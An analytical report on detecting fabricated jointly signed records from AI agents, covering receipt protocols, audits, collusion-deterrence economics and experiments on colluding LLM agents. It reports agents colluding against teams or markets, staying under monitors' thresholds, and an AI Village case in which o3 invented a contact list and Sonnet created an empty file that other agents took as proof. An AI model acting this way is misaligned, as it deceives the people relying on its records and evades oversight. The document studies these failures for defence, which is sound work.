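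With more signatures, a much lower rate of collusion is enough to make the signatures count against a record. Suppose that each honest agent independently signs 60% of true records, and that the agents collude on only one false record in 100. One signature gives a likelihood ratio of about 10 and two give about 29, but three give about 21 and ten about 0.6. Ten honest agents so rarely all sign the same true record that seeing ten signatures should make the lender think the record more likely to be fabricated than before.

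Gunn and colleagues found the same pattern in police line-ups. They used an experimental figure of 52% for how often a witness picks out a guilty suspect, and estimated that a witness picks an innocent one about 13% of the time. They then assumed that one line-up in 100 is biased, for instance because the suspect looks different from everyone else, and that witnesses at a biased line-up choose the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt never reaches 95%, and it falls as more than three witnesses agree. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. All ten would pick out a guilty suspect at a fair line-up only about once in 700 times, but they would all choose the suspect at a biased one about once in three.

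Gunn and colleagues connect this result with a rule of ancient Jewish law. A court of 23 judges, called the Sanhedrin, heard ordinary capital cases, and if all 23 voted to convict, the defendant went free. In the line-up model, when 23 witnesses are unanimous, the probability of guilt is barely above chance. The exact figures depend on assumptions such as the 90%, and Gunn and colleagues caution that real judges talk to each other, so their votes are not independent even in a fair trial.

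The decline occurs only because honest witnesses often fail to agree. A lender can therefore prevent it by requiring a second signature for every advance, so that honest suppliers obtain one too and having it no longer counts against a supplier. A missing second signature then becomes a warning sign. The first formula again gives the ratio, which cannot exceed 1/c.

### Why collusion rises with the stakes

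Supporters of joint records can reply that c is small in most trade. A buyer with real assets would take on a debt by colluding. An accomplice may also talk, demand a larger share or keep the money, and both parties leave signed evidence that a prosecutor could use. If they collude on only one in every 1,000 false records, two signatures give a ratio of about 286, more than 14 times the ratio from one. This reply is persuasive for small, routine jobs, because the second signature takes little effort to add and removes most honest mistakes.

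The reply weakens as the sums grow. Suppose it costs a fraudster $3,000 to register a second company, run an agent for it and give it a short trading history. A false invoice for $500 would lose money, while one for $40,000 could make a profit of $37,000. The gain grows with the size of the invoice, but the cost of an accomplice barely changes. The rate of collusion a lender measures on small jobs is therefore too low for large ones. For the same reason, an auditor who plants false $50 records to see which pairs of agents sign them learns little about what those pairs would do with $40,000 deals.

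The lender's own rules can also raise the rate of collusion. While lenders accept a supplier's word, a dishonest supplier needs only its own key. Once lenders require a second signature, the supplier needs an accomplice or a second identity, and some suppliers will get one. Past records will not show this increase, because they date from a time when a second signature earned nobody any money. xkumakichi suggests that payment services could require the caller's signature on receipts above a certain transaction value. Such a rule would stop a supplier acting alone, but it would apply to the transactions where two parties gain most by colluding.

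A lender that cannot tell which collusion rate applies should lean towards the worse one. Suppose it thinks that collusion on one false record in 1,000 and collusion on one in ten are equally likely. These rates give likelihood ratios of 286 and 9.8. To combine them, the lender should average the probability that a false record gets both signatures, which gives a ratio of about 19. Averaging the two ratios directly would wrongly give about 148.

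## The case for a witness outside the pair

A third signature added little in the earlier model because the colluding group always supplied it. Suppose instead that the third signer is the company that hosts the buyer's database. Neither the buyer nor the supplier controls it, and it would join only one in ten of their frauds. When it has not joined a fraud, it confirms one false record in 20 by mistake, as each honest agent does. If the pair colludes on one false record in 100, and all three always sign true records, the likelihood ratio for the three signatures is about 635. The ratio is 80 for the pair's signatures alone, and 99 with a third signer who always joins the fraud.

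The host's confirmation is weaker evidence if the colluders can deceive the host. They might rent a real database, fill it with invented customers and have it cleaned. An honest host would then confirm a job that no genuine buyer wanted. If they could fool the host half the time, the ratio would fall to about 178. The lender therefore has to consider both who controls the host and what the host could see.

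### Receipts from the service that an agent called

In *Notarized Agents* (2026), independent researcher Juan Figuera proposes Sello, a protocol in which the services an agent calls, such as a database host or a payment company, keep the records instead of the agent. Figuera compares this with Apple's network for finding lost items, in which strangers' iPhones report the position of a tag that has no internet connection.

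In the cleaning job, the supplier's agent has to reach a database that the hosting company runs. The agent carries an access token containing the supplier's public encryption key and a list of acceptable logs. The token's issuer signs it, so the agent cannot swap in a different key. The exchange then runs as follows:

1. The agent sends its request with the token, and the host checks the issuer's signature.
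2. The host carries out the request or refuses it.
3. The host writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of what it received and returned, the outcome (success, error or denied) and the time. It may add fields of its own, such as the number of rows deleted.
4. The host encrypts the receipt with the supplier's public key and signs the encrypted text with its own private key.
5. The host sends the signed receipt to a public log, which returns proof that the entry is in the list.

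To reconstruct what its agent did, the supplier hashes the token and searches the log for receipts that carry this hash. It checks each host's signature against a register of service keys and then decrypts the receipt. The agent never holds a host's key, so a faulty or hijacked agent cannot forge receipts. On Figuera's laptop, the service typically took only 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt of less than half a kilobyte.

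Figuera designed Sello for owners who distrust their own agent or the company that runs it for them, whereas the lender distrusts the owner, in this case the supplier. Only the supplier can decrypt the receipts, so the lender sees only those the supplier chooses to reveal. Figuera sketches an extension in which the service also encrypts each receipt to a regulator. The host could also encrypt receipts to a lender in the same way, but it would need the lender's key at the time of the cleaning, perhaps before the supplier thought of asking for an advance.

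### The assumption of one honest service

Sello depends on at least one of the services the agent calls being honest and uncompromised at the relevant time. Figuera concedes that if every service colludes with the agent's operator, Sello cannot detect what they fabricate together.

The lender needs the stronger assumption that an honest service saw the disputed action. If the supplier's agent also called an honest translation service, that service's receipt would be genuine but irrelevant. Figuera also counts another agent as a service, so when the buyer's agent calls the supplier's agent, the supplier signs the receipt. The lender would then have another statement from the supplier but still no outside witness.

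Figuera's defence against a colluding service is that a real job usually calls several services, so a receipt that none of the others supports is suspicious. Figuera does not formalise this defence or present it as a guarantee. It would help against one bribed host, but it fails against the staged job, where every service truthfully signs for work it did on worthless data.

An agent that makes no calls leaves no receipts, but neither does one that works through a channel that doesn't issue them, so the owner cannot tell from an empty log whether the agent was idle. Figuera suggests that chosen services could send a signal every few seconds whether or not the agent called them, so that a gap would point to suppression. The operator could block those signals too, and Figuera has not built the feature. The lender is in a better position than the owner because it starts from a claim that a particular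 job took place. If the host issues a receipt for every call, a supplier that cannot produce one for the cleaning probably did not do it.

Services have little reason to take part. In May 2026, Figuera reported no adoption and identified no law, commercial pressure or customer demand that would change this. Regulators might prescribe a receipt format under the European Union's logging rules for high-risk AI. Payment companies might settle only with services that issue receipts, or customers might pay more to use those services.

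Whether anyone can impose receipts depends on the setting. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department, distinguishes three settings: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share agreed rules, or agents meet in the open with no common authority. If the buyer and supplier trade on a marketplace, its operator can make receipts a condition of membership. Reid and colleagues argue that controls on collusion need to be compulsory in this way, because the owners of colluding agents usually profit and will not volunteer for monitoring. In the open setting, nobody has the authority to compel them. The framework leaves out cases in which the people behind an agent break the agreed rules, so it does not cover owners who invent a $40,000 invoice.

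### What a log can settle

Sello's log combines the hashes of all its entries into one short value, called the root, which changes if anyone alters an entry. Independent organisations, which engineers call witnesses, countersign each root, but they have seen only the log and know nothing about the cleaning.

Countersignatures from outside witnesses make it hard for the log's operator to show a lender one list of records and a tax inspector another. The lender can therefore rely on the log to establish a record's date and to show that its wording hasn't changed.

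Suppose the supplier pledges the same job to two lenders, giving one a record for $40,000 and the other a record for $25,000. The log accepts both. The lenders could discover the conflict by searching for the buyer's order, but only if the log supports that search and returns every match. Figuera warns that an operator could return ten receipts when twenty exist, and those ten would still pass every check. To guard against this, a lender can download the entire log or query several independent logs. The operator could also sign a statement that its answer is complete, but Sello's first version does not provide for this.

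These mechanisms cannot guarantee that an entry is true. Reid and colleagues recommend that each organisation sign its part of a shared log, but add that the signature "does not prove the action happened".

They also describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace. In mid-2025 one agent, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. It asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look the list up, and Sonnet created an empty file with a fitting name. Agents that came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four of them spent four days looking for the list, although humans repeatedly told them it didn't exist. A log would have helped a person trace the file to Sonnet, but it would also have given the agents one more official-looking entry to believe. Reid and colleagues suggest labelling each shared file with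 its creator and the evidence behind it, which would have distinguished Sonnet's empty file from a list that somebody had found.

### Repeating the work

A lender that can obtain the original database can clean it again, which engineers call re-execution. The lender runs the same version of the program on the same input, hashes the output and compares that hash with the result hash in the record. A match shows that the recorded result follows from the input.

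The comparison fails if the program does not give the same output every time. A language model may word its answer differently on each run, which changes the hash. The lender then has to check the content itself, for instance by counting the duplicates that remain in the cleaned file. Counting takes less work than cleaning, and it does not repeat any fault in the supplier's program, as running the program again would.

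The lender can check a sample instead of every row. It gets the cleaned file, confirms that the file's hash matches the log entry, and checks 60 rows chosen at random. If 5% of the rows are still wrong, the sample will contain at least one of them about 95% of the time. The supplier cannot fix the chosen rows before the check, because the changed file would no longer match the logged hash.

Nobody can rerun a payment or an email to a customer without sending it again, and privacy rules may stop the buyer from giving its customer data to a lender. The staged job is a more serious problem for the lender, because an agent can properly clean a database of invented customers. Re-execution would confirm that the work was done, but not that the buyer is a real business that will pay $40,000 for it.

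### Bank, delivery and access records

To check whether the sale was real, the lender can ask firms that deal with the buyer and supplier for other reasons. The lender cannot yet look for the payment, because the invoice is not due for sixty days, but the buyer's bank may be able to show whether the buyer has money and whether its past payments to the supplier came back through another account. For physical goods, the carrier has a delivery record. The database host probably keeps an access log, even if it knows nothing about Sello.

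The lender should get these records directly from the firms, as auditors do when they ask a bank to confirm a balance, because the supplier could alter any copy it passes on.

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a reliable record can help. In one experiment, agents had to schedule meetings while hostile agents kept repeating that one colleague was away all week. The false claim took hold in 8 of 40 cases. When the experimenters gave every agent an unalterable record of the colleague's true availability, the claim took hold in none of 40, although the attackers sent about as many messages as before.

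This test was easy because the experimenters guaranteed that the record was correct and placed it in each agent's working text, so no agent had to decide to look it up. The trading agents in *Emergent Misaligned Communication* could consult a banking ledger but still made false claims about payments. A buyer that wants its agent's signature to count as evidence should therefore use software that fetches the host's record before every signature, rather than relying on the agent to ask for it.

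### Hardware proof of which software ran

Some processors can hash the program they load and sign that hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. The lender then relies on the chipmaker, which has no stake in the invoice. Such proof is most useful when it covers the buyer's agent. For example, a published program could open the delivered file, count the duplicates and sign the record only if the count is low enough. If the agent's signing key is locked inside the chip and only that program can use it, a valid signature means the agent didn't sign without opening the file. The buyer's owner also can't order the agent to sign regardless of what the program finds.

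The owner can still choose the program's input, and an honest program will count the duplicates in a staged database and sign the count. A fault in the program would also affect every buyer that used it.

In InterSAGE, Zou and colleagues propose recording each agent's actions in a chain of signed, linked hashes. The kernel, the core of the operating system, protects the signing key. They present the lack of a shared ledger or trusted third party as an advantage, but it is a drawback for the lender because the supplier runs the machine. Unless hardware also verifies the kernel, the lender has to trust that the supplier did not modify it. They have left detailed proofs and performance measurements for later papers.

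### Questioning the signers separately

In the Greek version of the Book of Daniel, two elders accuse a married woman, Susanna, of meeting a lover in her garden, and the assembly condemns her to death on their word. Daniel separates the elders and asks each one which tree he saw the couple under. One names a mastic tree and the other an oak. The elders had agreed on the accusation but not on the tree, and the contradiction saves Susanna.

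The lender could ask each agent which table had the most duplicates, or which customer appeared most often. Suppose it asks three such questions, and that honest agents match on each one 95% of the time, while liars who have not rehearsed the answer match 10% of the time. If the answers are independent across questions, three matches give a likelihood ratio of about 857.

These figures assume that each liar invents an answer alone. Two agents that share a memory file will read the same answer from it, even if someone has cleaned the database. Agents that share weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds, may invent the same answer without any contact because the same guess is the most likely one for both. If liars match 60% of the time, three matches give a ratio of only about 4.

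Colluders can also prepare better than the elders did. A language model can write a detailed false history of the job, including row counts and error messages, in seconds, and the owners can give both agents a copy. The lender would do better to ask about details that the database host can confirm. A mismatch between the agents' accounts is still informative, though honest agents may disagree when they saw different parts of the job.

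As a related precaution for groups of agents that vote, Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the other agents' answers from each agent until it has given its own, and varying the order in which agents contribute. This stops agents from following the first speaker, but it doesn't help if they all picked up the same mistake from a shared file.

One advantage of questioning software is that the lender could restore a saved copy of an agent and interview it repeatedly, asking the questions in a different order each time, without the agent remembering the previous interview. For this to work, the owner would have to supply an unaltered copy.

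### Measuring joint deviation from a goal

Nakamura and colleagues built Colosseum, which first appeared in February 2026, to detect collusion from its effects. Agents work on a task with a known group score. In one task, they divide software jobs among themselves, and the team gains by finishing important jobs cheaply and loses when two agents claim the same one. A coalition counts as collusive at level Δ if its choices leave the team at least Δ below the reference result:

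F(x\*) − F(x) ≥ Δ

Here F is the team's score, x\* is the set of choices the agents would make without collusion, and x is the set they made.

A second measure, coalition advantage, shows who gained. An agent's regret is how much better its result could have been if it had chosen differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. Coalition advantage is the average regret of agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of those inside it. A positive figure means the coalition did better for itself than the others did.

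The November revision covers 19 models. The experimenters gave two agents a private channel, with no instruction or hint to collude, and compared the results with runs without the channel. A language model that rated the conversations for collusion scored them 0.51 points higher on a scale from 0 to 5. Coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the experiment found no reliable change in what the agents did. The abstract describes a propensity to collude in most models, which the evidence, averaged across models, supports for their conversations but not for their actions. One model, GPT-4.1-mini, gained a significant advantage over 50 paired runs, but the experimenters had picked it for this larger test because it had already shown a large effect.

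For the lender, then, suspicious messages between two agents do not establish fraud, but reading them can help prevent it. In 40 paired runs with agents instructed to favour their coalition, the average coalition advantage fell from 3.8 to 0.4 when a monitor read the private channel and reported any coalition planning to the whole team.

Colosseum's measures require an auditor who knows the group's goal and which agents to suspect. The buyer and supplier share no goal that their fraud would harm, since both gain and the lender bears the loss. Even within a team, the total score can look normal despite collusion. In a simulated hospital, coalitions instructed to benefit themselves covertly usually gained an advantage when they included the agent in charge of supplies, while the overall result stayed close to that of honest teams.

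A lender can compare the pair's record with those of similar pairs of companies. If buyers in those pairs dispute three in every 100 deliveries, the chance of seeing no disputes in 200 deliveries is only about one in 440. An excellent supplier would also have a record without disputes, so the record is a reason to inspect the pair's next job but doesn't prove fraud.

### Planting false records

An auditor can measure common error by giving agents records it knows to be false. It might send both agents completion messages for jobs that never ran, mixed in with their ordinary work, and count how often both sign.

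Suppose the auditor plants 300 false records and the two agents never both approve one. If the true rate of joint approval is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that probability to 5% gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the agents jointly approve no more than about 1% of such records. When there are no joint approvals, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 planted records. One joint approval in 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. By the same calculation, the 40 meeting-scheduling cases without a false belief are compatible with a true rate as high as 7%.

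The test can detect the shared mistakes modelled earlier. If each agent approves 5% of false records and their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, they jointly approve about 2.6%. The auditor should see about eight joint approvals in 300 false records, and would see none in only about one in 2,900 tests. If the mistakes are independent, the joint rate is 0.25%, and the auditor would see no joint approvals in almost half of tests. A clean result is therefore strong evidence against heavily correlated mistakes, but it does not establish that the agents err independently.

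The 1% limit applies only to the kinds of falsehood the auditor planted. If all 300 records imitate a program that crashed halfway, the auditor learns little about misread contracts. Reid and colleagues recommend testing human reviewers in a similar way, by slipping known-bad outputs among the items awaiting approval. For cases taken from past work, they suggest first establishing the right answer with enough time and resources, then comparing it with what reviewers catch under a normal workload.

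A clean test result doesn't put an upper bound on how much the agents collude. Colluders may notice the test, and they can pass it even if they don't notice it. They know which deliveries they invented, so they can sign those false records and reject all others. Reid and colleagues argue more generally that a single example proves an agent can do something, but no practical number of tests proves that it can't if it has a reason to hide the ability.

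If joint mistakes are at their upper limit of 0.99% and the agents always sign true records, the earlier formula gives their two signatures a likelihood ratio of about 50 when they collude on one false record in 100. When they collude on one in ten, the ratio is about 9, close to the ceiling of 10 at that rate of collusion. Reducing collusion requires unannounced checks on real jobs, with penalties large enough to deter it.

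The table compares the designs. Omission here means that someone left an event or a document out of the record.

| Design | Collusion | Common error | Common control | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency log | Fixes the date and wording of a false story | No help | No help | Reveals deleted entries, but not events that nobody entered |
| Receipt from the called service (Sello) | Helps if an honest service saw the event; a staged job passes | Helps if the service observed the result itself | Helps if the signers' owner does not control the service | Weak, because an agent can avoid services that issue receipts |
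| Repeating the work | Exposes work that nobody did; a staged job passes | Strong if the lender uses a different method | Same as for collusion | Covers only jobs the lender knows about |
| Bank, delivery and access records | Strong against invented deliveries and buyers without money | Strong if the records cover the event | May reveal shared accounts | May reveal payments or visits that the signers left out |
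| Hardware proof of software | Prevents signatures on command; false inputs pass | Rules out unopened files, but not faults in the program | Little help, because one owner can run two approved machines | No help |
| Separate questioning | Good against an unrehearsed story, weak against a shared script | Weak if both agents used the same source | Weak, because one owner can brief both agents | May reveal an event that only one agent mentions |
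| Joint deviation from a goal | Picks out pairs to inspect | May reveal losses without their cause | May reveal accounts that always favour each other | Needs complete data |
| Planted false records | Sets no limit | Limits the rate for the kinds of error planted | No help | No help |

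## The case for making false joint records unprofitable

Economists who study collusion usually assume that two people will make a dishonest side deal whenever both would profit from it. They then look for audits, penalties and rewards that would make the deal unprofitable. A lender that takes this approach needs to know what a false record is worth to the buyer and supplier, how often it would catch them and how much they can lose. It doesn't have to estimate how many buyers and suppliers are honest.

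### The penalty that deters a false record

Suppose the buyer and supplier invent the cleaning job and obtain a $40,000 advance. The lender audits 2% of its records, always recognises a false one, and then takes back the money and imposes a penalty F. The pair keep $40,000 in 98 cases out of 100 and pay the penalty in the other two, so the fraud loses money on average only if:

0.02 × F > 0.98 × $40,000

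The penalty therefore has to exceed $1.96 million, or 49 times the invoice. It would have to exceed $360,000 if the lender audited 10% of records, and $40,000 if it audited half. These figures assume that auditors recognise every false record they examine. If they recognise only half, auditing 2% of records deters no better than auditing 1% perfectly, and the necessary penalty rises to $3.96 million.

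A shell company can't pay sums like these. If it had only $10,000 to lose beyond the advance, the lender would have to audit more than 80% of its records. Penalising the agent instead of its owner achieves even less. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, point out that a developer can slightly modify a sanctioned agent and re-release it with a clean reputation at almost no cost.

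### Side deals with the inspector

More frequent audits help only if the auditor tells the truth. The working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) gives the example of an engineer who samples a worker's output and reports the number of faulty pieces to the owner, who cannot judge quality. The engineer has no reason to lie if the owner pays him a fixed salary and can see every payment between him and the worker. But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, the two will agree to under-report the faults, and the owner will learn nothing from the engineer, whatever the salary.

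Tirole's formal model has the same three players, and *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009) sets out its assumptions. The worker's productivity is either high or low, and only the worker always knows which. A highly productive worker could pretend to be unproductive and slack off, so the owner has to pay extra to get full effort. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of the worker's productivity. This proof would save the owner the extra pay, so the worker will pay the supervisor to hide it. The supervisor can hide proof but cannot fake it.

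The owner's best contract leaves the supervisor and worker with nothing to gain from a side deal. It rewards the supervisor for proof of high productivity and weakens the worker's incentives, so that the worker has less extra pay to protect. The supervisor finds proof only by chance, so the reward makes their income uncertain. Preventing side deals therefore costs the owner extra only if the supervisor is cautious and wants compensation for that risk.

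A buyer that signs for a delivery is in effect the supplier's supervisor. But the two can fabricate a delivery record as well as suppress one, so they are closer to the engineer and worker than to the players in the formal model. A reward for honesty would work better if the lender also required proof that the signers could not produce even together, such as the database host's access log. Tirole also argued that long relationships help side deals survive, and saw this as a reason to hire outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. A marketplace could similarly pick a different inspector for each job.

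Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, added a second kind of auditor. Their model has shareholders, a manager with private information, an internal auditor who costs nothing but may collude with the manager, and an external auditor who is expensive but never colludes. Audits are imperfect in this model. They found that the shareholders' best contract may include random external audits. In the lender's case, the buyer's signature corresponds to the free internal audit, and a check by the database host could serve as the external one.

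They also found that the harshest penalty is not the best one, because managers who face larger penalties offer auditors larger bribes. A supplier facing a $1.96 million penalty would pay an auditor almost $2 million to overlook the false record, if it had the money. The penalty that deters fraud at a 2% audit rate therefore works only if nobody can bribe the auditor.

Kofman and Lawarree (1996) observe in *On the optimality of allowing collusion* that an owner who can't tell which auditors would refuse a bribe anyway has to pay the honest ones to refuse too. The owner could instead tolerate some collusion and accept weaker deterrence.

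### Secrets between colluders

Colluders may also distrust each other. *Collusion under Asymmetric Information* (Laffont and Martimort, 1997) models a principal, such as a government buying a service, and agents who each have private information, such as their own costs. The agents can talk and make a binding side deal, but cannot see each other's information. A contract is collusion-proof if no side deal would make the agents better off.

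According to Che and Kim, Laffont and Martimort showed that the principal can prevent collusion at no cost if each agent's information is statistically independent of the other's. The colluders must bargain without knowing what the deal is worth to their partner, and each has a reason to mislead the other. The principal can design the contract so that this difficulty eliminates any gain from colluding.

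The result changes when the agents' information is related. *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 2000) considers agents who share a public good, such as a bridge, and whose private valuations tend to be high or low together. If the agents could not collude, the principal could compare their reports and penalise unlikely combinations. Because they can collude, even the best contract sacrifices some efficiency. The lender faces this harder problem because its two agents inspect the same database, so their information is closely related.

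An unproven statement may still have some value if the colluders keep secrets from each other. Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003) found in *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* that a supervisor's unverifiable reports remain useful if the supervisor and the worker hide information from each other. Two strangers' signatures could therefore be worth something to the lender even without an access log. An owner who commands both signers can read everything either agent knows, so the lender has no secrecy to exploit.

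### A reward for the first signer to report

An owner with one corruptible inspector has to outbid the worker. A worker who would gain $40,000 from a false report would pay the inspector almost that much, and a reward larger than the bribe would leave the owner no better off. *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) showed that the owner can do better with two inspectors, even if both would take bribes. The inspectors visit at the same time, and each obtains proof of what they find. If their reports differ, the owner rewards the one who tells the truth and punishes the other.

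The worker now has to split the $40,000, so he can offer each inspector at most $20,000. An inspector who expects the other to lie will tell the truth if the reward is above $20,000. An inspector who expects the other to tell the truth will also tell the truth if the punishment is at least as large as the bribe.

The lender could use this approach on the signers themselves. Suppose the buyer and supplier have each deposited $25,000. The first to report a false record before the lender pays out gets back its own deposit and receives its partner's. If the partner stays silent, a signer earns $25,000 by reporting and $20,000 by also staying silent. If the partner reports, a signer that also reports has an even chance of gaining or losing $25,000, while one that stays silent is certain to lose $25,000. Reporting is better in both cases, so neither can trust the other enough to begin. Splitting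 the advance unevenly doesn't help them, because one would then receive less than $20,000 and have even more reason to report.

The lender has replaced a $1.96 million penalty with a $25,000 deposit, and the reward costs the lender nothing. But the supplier wanted an advance because it was short of cash, and it may not have $25,000 to lock away.

Competition authorities use a similar method, which Idowu and colleagues describe as a "race to confess", against cartels. The truck maker MAN revealed a European price-fixing cartel and received full immunity, which saved it a fine of about €1.2 billion. In 2016 the European Commission fined other members a total of €2.93 billion.

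Rewarding a confession works only under several conditions. Kofman and Lawarree note that the inspectors must not communicate, and that collusion becomes more likely if they play the same game repeatedly. The buyer and supplier have to communicate, and they may plan more than one fraud. If they expect to pass twelve false invoices, each would give up $240,000 by reporting the first, so a $25,000 reward would not tempt them. The lender also needs proof from whoever confesses, or a buyer could win an honest supplier's deposit by falsely accusing it.

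Sending two inspectors to every job would be expensive. Kofman and Lawarree found that if the owner sends a second inspector only some of the time, the owner can prevent bribery only by sometimes telling that inspector that they are second, without letting the worker know whether they have been told. An inspector who knows that a colleague has already lied is certain of the reward, and will demand a larger bribe than the worker can profitably pay.

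None of this works if one owner controls both the buyer and the supplier. A report then moves $25,000 from one of the owner's accounts to another and costs the owner the $40,000 advance. Raising the reward makes matters worse. If the lender paid $30,000 for a report but collected only $25,000 from the accused, the owner could stage frauds, report them and earn $5,000 each time. The owner still risks losing both deposits in an audit, but they total $50,000, so the lender would have to audit more than 44% of its records to make the fraud unprofitable.

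### Paying agents according to each other's reports

Sometimes nobody can check a report. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005), by Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser, proposes a method called peer prediction for getting honest ratings from customers whose experiences nobody else can observe. The method uses each customer's rating to predict another customer's rating, and pays the first customer according to how accurate the prediction is.

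Suppose the lender asks two agents to inspect separate samples of the cleaned database. Half of all jobs are good and half are poor, and an inspector finds a clean sample in 90% of good jobs and 30% of poor ones. An agent that finds a clean sample should expect the other to find one too with a probability of 75%. After a faulty sample, that probability is 37.5%. The lender pays $10 × (1 − error²), where the error is the gap between the predicted probability and the other agent's report, counted as 1 for clean and 0 for faulty:

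| Agent's own report | Payment if the other reports clean | Payment if the other reports faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | $9.38 | $4.38 |
| Faulty | $6.09 | $8.59 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent expects to earn more by telling the truth. An agent that finds a clean sample expects $8.13 for reporting it truthfully and $6.72 for lying, and one that finds a faulty sample expects $7.66 for the truth and $6.25 for a lie. Over many jobs, two honest agents average $7.94 each, but if both agree to report "clean" every time without opening the file, each earns more, at $9.38.

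In *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2009), Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings compared each report with several others and used a computer to search for payments that would make agreed lies less profitable than honesty. In a simple version with four inspectors, the lender pays $20 to each member of the majority when the reports split three to one, and nothing otherwise. With the same figures as before, an agent still does better by telling the truth if the others are honest. Honest agents average $5.87 each, while four agents that all report "clean" earn nothing.

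The four could still agree that three will report "clean" and one "faulty", collect $60 and take $15 each. No payment rule can prevent this if it depends only on reports from agents that all collude and share the money, because some combination of reports always pays the group the most and the agents can submit it whatever they found. A lender with only two signers has the same problem, so at least one report has to come from an honest outsider.

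Even with an honest outsider, the payments are too small to deter fraud. An agent that found a faulty sample loses only $1.41 by calling it clean. The lender would have to raise the payments in the table about 14,000-fold to outweigh a $20,000 share of a fraud, which would cost more than the invoice. Peer prediction is better suited to agents that might skip an inspection to save effort than to agents with a lot to gain from lying.

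### Forfeitable deposits in tests on AI agents

The economists' models assume that people calculate their gains and act on them, which a language model may not do. *Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested deposits and rewards on agents that control robots. Each agent lodges a deposit when it joins the system. The first colluder to report the plan with valid evidence receives the other colluders' deposits, but only if it reports before the damage is done. A reporter must also lodge a second deposit, which it loses if the accused agents do not then behave as it predicted.

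In simulations, ten agents competed for tasks that paid 100 units each. The agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT-5.4 or DeepSeek-V3.2, and two to five of them could form a group to monopolise tasks or block the others. Without a deposit, every model colluded all the time. With the models set to give their most predictable answers, collusion fell to zero at a deposit of 1,000 units for Gemini and 2,000 for DeepSeek. With more random answers, collusion came close to zero in all three models only at deposits of 3,000 to 4,000 units.

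The reward contributed to this result. When Liu and colleagues removed it and kept the deposit at 500 units, ChatGPT's collusion rate rose from 53% to 67%. Without the reward, DeepSeek still colluded 53% of the time at a deposit of 4,000, so a heavy penalty alone did not deter it.

The theory does not fully explain how these models behaved. Liu and colleagues derive a minimum safe deposit of half the number of tasks multiplied by an agent's profit per task. For 1,000 tasks, a deposit of 2,000 units is enough only if an agent makes at most 4 units of profit on a task that pays 100. The models may have responded to the warning about penalties as much as to the sums. A fraudster who writes their own agent's instructions could tell it to ignore that warning.

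Liu and colleagues also report that system performance returned to normal once an agent reported the collusion. In those runs, they had decided in advance that one colluder would report it, so the result shows the effect of a report but not how likely agents are to make one.

The method is weaker when only two agents collude. Liu and colleagues expect colluders to demand collateral from each other and confiscate it from anyone who reports, so the method hides the reporter's identity among all ten agents. In one test, removing this anonymity raised DeepSeek's collusion rate from 63% to 85%. But if only the buyer and supplier know that an invoice is false, each can tell who reported it. Even without identifying the reporter, they could agree to destroy both parties' collateral if anyone reports. In the earlier example, collateral of just over $5,000 each would cancel the advantage of reporting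 over silence, as long as each expected the other to stay silent. Liu and colleagues also assume that every agent is an independent party, so their analysis excludes agents under common control.

### Enforced rules and written prohibitions

A marketplace could instruct agents not to collude, or it could enforce penalties for collusion. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in a simulated market where two firms run by AI agents repeatedly chose how much of two products to make. The firms could collude without exchanging messages if each left one product to the other, which reduced competition and raised profits. The experimenters measured collusion by comparing how much each firm specialised, and how much one firm dominated each product, with the outcome for competing firms.

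They ran the market 90 times under each of three sets of rules, using three models and the three possible pairings of different models:

| Rules | Runs with severe collusion | Runs with strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| Written prohibition in the agents' instructions | 44.4% | 68.9% |
| Warnings, fines and suspensions | 5.6% | 24.4% |

The written prohibition made no reliable difference, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. Under the enforced rules, a program monitored the firms' output and issued a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues designed these rules so that the chance of a sanction multiplied by its cost would at least equal the gain from colluding, a condition like the one for the $40,000 invoice.

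The threat of penalties alone did not stop the agents from colluding. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines, so much of the improvement probably came from correcting agents after they had begun to collude. The first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average, and penalties may be less effective once collusion is established.

The program also measured the same things as the experimenters, specialisation and market dominance. An agent could learn to stay below the program's thresholds and collude in some other way, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds encourage this. Their program had access to every firm's output in every round, which made a sanction likely and allowed moderate fines to work. A lender that audits one record in 50 sees far less. Even if it copied the schedule of fines exactly and took all of the $40,000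 gain whenever it caught a false record, the fraud would still earn an average of $39,200.

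## False records that both sides confirmed in company accounts

Auditors have long compared one company's records with another's. The comparison catches many honest mistakes, but it has failed in some very large frauds because the outsider who confirmed the record took part in the deception.

### One sale in two sets of books

Double-entry bookkeeping, which Italian merchants already used in the Middle Ages, records every transaction in at least two accounts. A debit raises what a company owns or spends, and a credit raises what it owes or earns. The debits and credits for each transaction must be equal. When the supplier sells the $40,000 cleaning job on credit, the two companies make four entries:

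| Company | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
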